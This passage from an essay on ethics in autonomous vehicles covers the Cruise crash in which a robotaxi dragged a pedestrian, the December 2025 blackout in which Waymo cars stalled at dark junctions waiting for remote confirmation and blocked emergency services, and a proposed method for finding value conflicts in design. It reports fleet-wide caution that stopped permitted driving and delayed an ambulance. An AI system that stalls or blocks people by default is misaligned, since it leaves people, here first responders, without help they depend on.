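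The evidence of a perception error is strong. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent found the car failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. The software recorded a side impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person.

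The duty not to drag an injured woman along the road clearly outweighs the duty to clear a lane, so this case wasn't a moral dilemma. Better information would have settled the matter, and a better ethical framework therefore might not have helped. For example, the risk-weighing planner described earlier calculates risks only for road users the car has detected, so it would have counted no risk to a woman missing from its model.

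Some rules need less information than others, however. Compare three that Cruise could have given the car:

| Rule | What the car must detect | Would it have stayed still? |
|---|---|---|
| Never move with a person underneath | The person | No |
| Stay still after a frontal collision | Which part of the car was hit | No |
| Stay still after any collision until a remote worker has checked | That there was a collision | Yes |

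Koopman favours something like the third rule. The car waited a twentieth of a second before moving again. Cruise's remote staff connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, and one of them later described seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. If the car had waited several seconds, it might not have dragged her, even if it had made all the same perception errors.

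There is also some evidence of ethical dissonance. San Francisco officials had complained about driverless cars blocking traffic, and in August 2023 a long line of stalled Cruise cars clogged streets in the North Beach district. Koopman suggests that such criticism could have led designers to favour getting out of the way quickly. This is a guess about the designers' motives, but even before the crash, the cars were expected both to stay put when in doubt and to keep the road clear.

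California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities commission, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. The company tried to show the officials a video but didn't point out the dragging, and internet problems probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

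### Waiting for an answer in the dark

A rule that a car must wait for a remote worker works well only if enough remote workers are available. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. But a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it can cross, and it waits until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment.

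In a filing to the utilities commission, Waymo (2026) gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some signals have failed, but the cars cross without notable problems. |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power. |
| 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and some cars wait at dark junctions. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall the cars. |
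| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The city and the press reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but they seem to have counted each stop as a separate car.

The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

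### A shortage that exposed a conflict

Limited staff capacity explains much of what happened. The cars kept working for about five hours, then stalled when there were more requests than the staff could handle. Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman's view that this was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software failure in the cars.

The cars' uncertainty about whether they could cross the junctions also contributed, because it led them to request help. But this uncertainty is harmless on an ordinary day, when somebody answers promptly.

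A car blocking an ambulance ought to clear the way, and it ought not to enter a junction without knowing that doing so is safe. Usually a car could do both by crossing carefully, so it did not face a moral dilemma. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. More than 96% of the long stops also ended with the car driving away by itself, but this is weaker evidence, because some of those cars may have needed an answer before it was safe to move.

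The case for ethical dissonance is stronger. Whenever a car was unsure, Waymo's requirement that it seek confirmation conflicted with the city's need for clear roads, with or without a blackout. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* notes that city officials had documented dozens of unexpected stops by driverless cars before August 2023. The conflict stayed small when staff answered the cars quickly, but it became dangerous on 20 December because there were too few staff.

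### Eight hundred cautious cars

If one car waits thirty seconds for the check at a dark junction, the drivers behind it lose thirty seconds, and the delay may prevent a crash. Designers who tested a single car would therefore have good reason to let it request a check in any uncertain case.

Remote staff can fall behind when many cars need their help at once. Suppose 800 robotaxis are out in a blackout, and the staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour. If each car sends one request for every hour it spends driving, the staff can keep up. If each sends two, the staff can keep only 600 cars moving, and the other 200 are waiting for an answer at any given time.

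| Requests per hour of driving | Cars waiting at any time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few | Short |
| 2 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 400 | 20 minutes |

These invented figures show how a small increase in caution can stop a quarter of a fleet. In a test with one car, waits would be short at all three rates. According to KQED, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide in March 2026, or about one for every 43.

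The harm from each stop can also grow with the number of stops. Koopman said, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." An ambulance can drive around one stalled car or take another street, but it may have no good route left if cars are stalled at several junctions. Dark signals confuse human drivers too, but they don't all react the same way, whereas cars with the same software are likely to register the same uncertainty at the same time.

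A company that installs one rule in every car can apply Kant's universal-law test, usually treated as a thought experiment, in practice and measure the result. The rule "wait until a person confirms" works for every car only if enough people are available to confirm.

Caution causes less disruption when it comes earlier. A car that stays at the depot blocks nobody, and one that parks at the kerb before it reaches a situation it may not be able to handle blocks very few people. Waymo suspended its service, but almost an hour after requests surged. A rule to stop sending out cars once the queue of requests reached a certain length would have been just as cautious and probably less harmful.

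### More decisive cars

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), the company's director of product management says that cars in a regional outage no longer need to send these requests. A state law required robotaxi companies, by July 2026, to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds.

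These changes suit a repeat of the same blackout, but an earthquake could also cut the connection between the cars and the company. The December outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In a commentary for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), a legal scholar points out that if all wireless communication had failed, the cars couldn't have received remote help. Each car therefore needs a safe default for when it can't reach the company.

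Making every car more decisive carries the opposite risk. If the software is wrong about when to cross, every car in the fleet will make the same mistake. Several incidents in 2026, after the blackout update, involved cars that moved when they should have waited, though it would be unfair to blame the update without evidence.

In one case, a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at a junction, but something then briefly hid the officer from view, and there was a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November. The case resembles the Cruise crash, in which the software lost track of a pedestrian it had been monitoring for half a minute. In both cases, the car had to remember people it could no longer see in order to apply a rule about them.

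Other Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. One car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide while it worked on a remedy. The two recalls, one concerning closed lanes and the other traffic officers, each covered all 4,488 of its vehicles.

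In July 2026, the federal road safety agency said it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026) reports that Texas decided to require licences and emergency response plans.

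### Looking for conflicts before the cars are on the road

Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) propose in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* that designers look for conflicts like these in advance. They think classical moral dilemmas are rare in everyday traffic but trade-offs between values are common. In their model, a car has a conflict if, given its beliefs, none of its options clearly serves its goals best. Designers can respond by changing the car's goals, beliefs or available actions.

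For example, a car might legally overtake cyclists but pass close enough to frighten them. The car can't detect their fear, so its software doesn't represent the conflict. Designers could add a way to detect discomfort, forbid close overtaking, or give the cyclists' comfort priority over a quick journey.

The Cruise crash was similar, but changing the car's goals would have been a less reliable fix. Even if the software had ranked protecting people far above clearing the lane, the car could still have pulled over, because the software had not detected anyone underneath it. Better detection there, or a ban on moving after a collision, would have addressed the problem more directly.

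To find conflicts, developers begin with rough assumptions about what stakeholders value. They model how the car, cyclists and others behave, then use simulation or a systematic search to find situations where their goals clash. Stakeholders discuss these situations, and the developers revise the model and search again. After the car is in use, public complaints can reveal conflicts the developers missed.

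The designers then specify which conflicts the car may settle itself and when it must hand over control. In Rakow and colleagues' motorway example, the car may decide how to balance emissions, journey time and smooth traffic. The driver accepts a journey up to 20% longer, and the car must request input if it is 85% confident that the journey will exceed that limit.

Before any handover, the car estimates the last moment an answer would be useful and prepares a fallback in case none comes. This could have helped in the blackout, when Waymo's cars waited without a deadline. If designers had been required to specify a fallback, they might have programmed the cars to pull over before the junction if it was safe.

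But, as with the dam's two rules, the search can find only conflicts that can occur in its model. If the model contains one car and one remote worker who always answers, handing over control will look safe every time. Developers would have to include hundreds of cars making requests at once, and perhaps a failed phone network, to find the conflict that occurred on 20 December.

So far, Rakow and colleagues have presented a design and some worked examples, but no experiment or road test. It isn't known whether their search would find serious conflicts that engineers would otherwise miss, or whether a car could recognise a conflict and hand it over quickly enough in traffic.

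They also leave open how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned. One suggestion is a quota, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance driven. That may work for emissions, because lower emissions on one stretch can offset higher emissions on another. It would not work for emergency vehicles, because giving way to nineteen ambulances does not help the patient in a twentieth that the car blocks.
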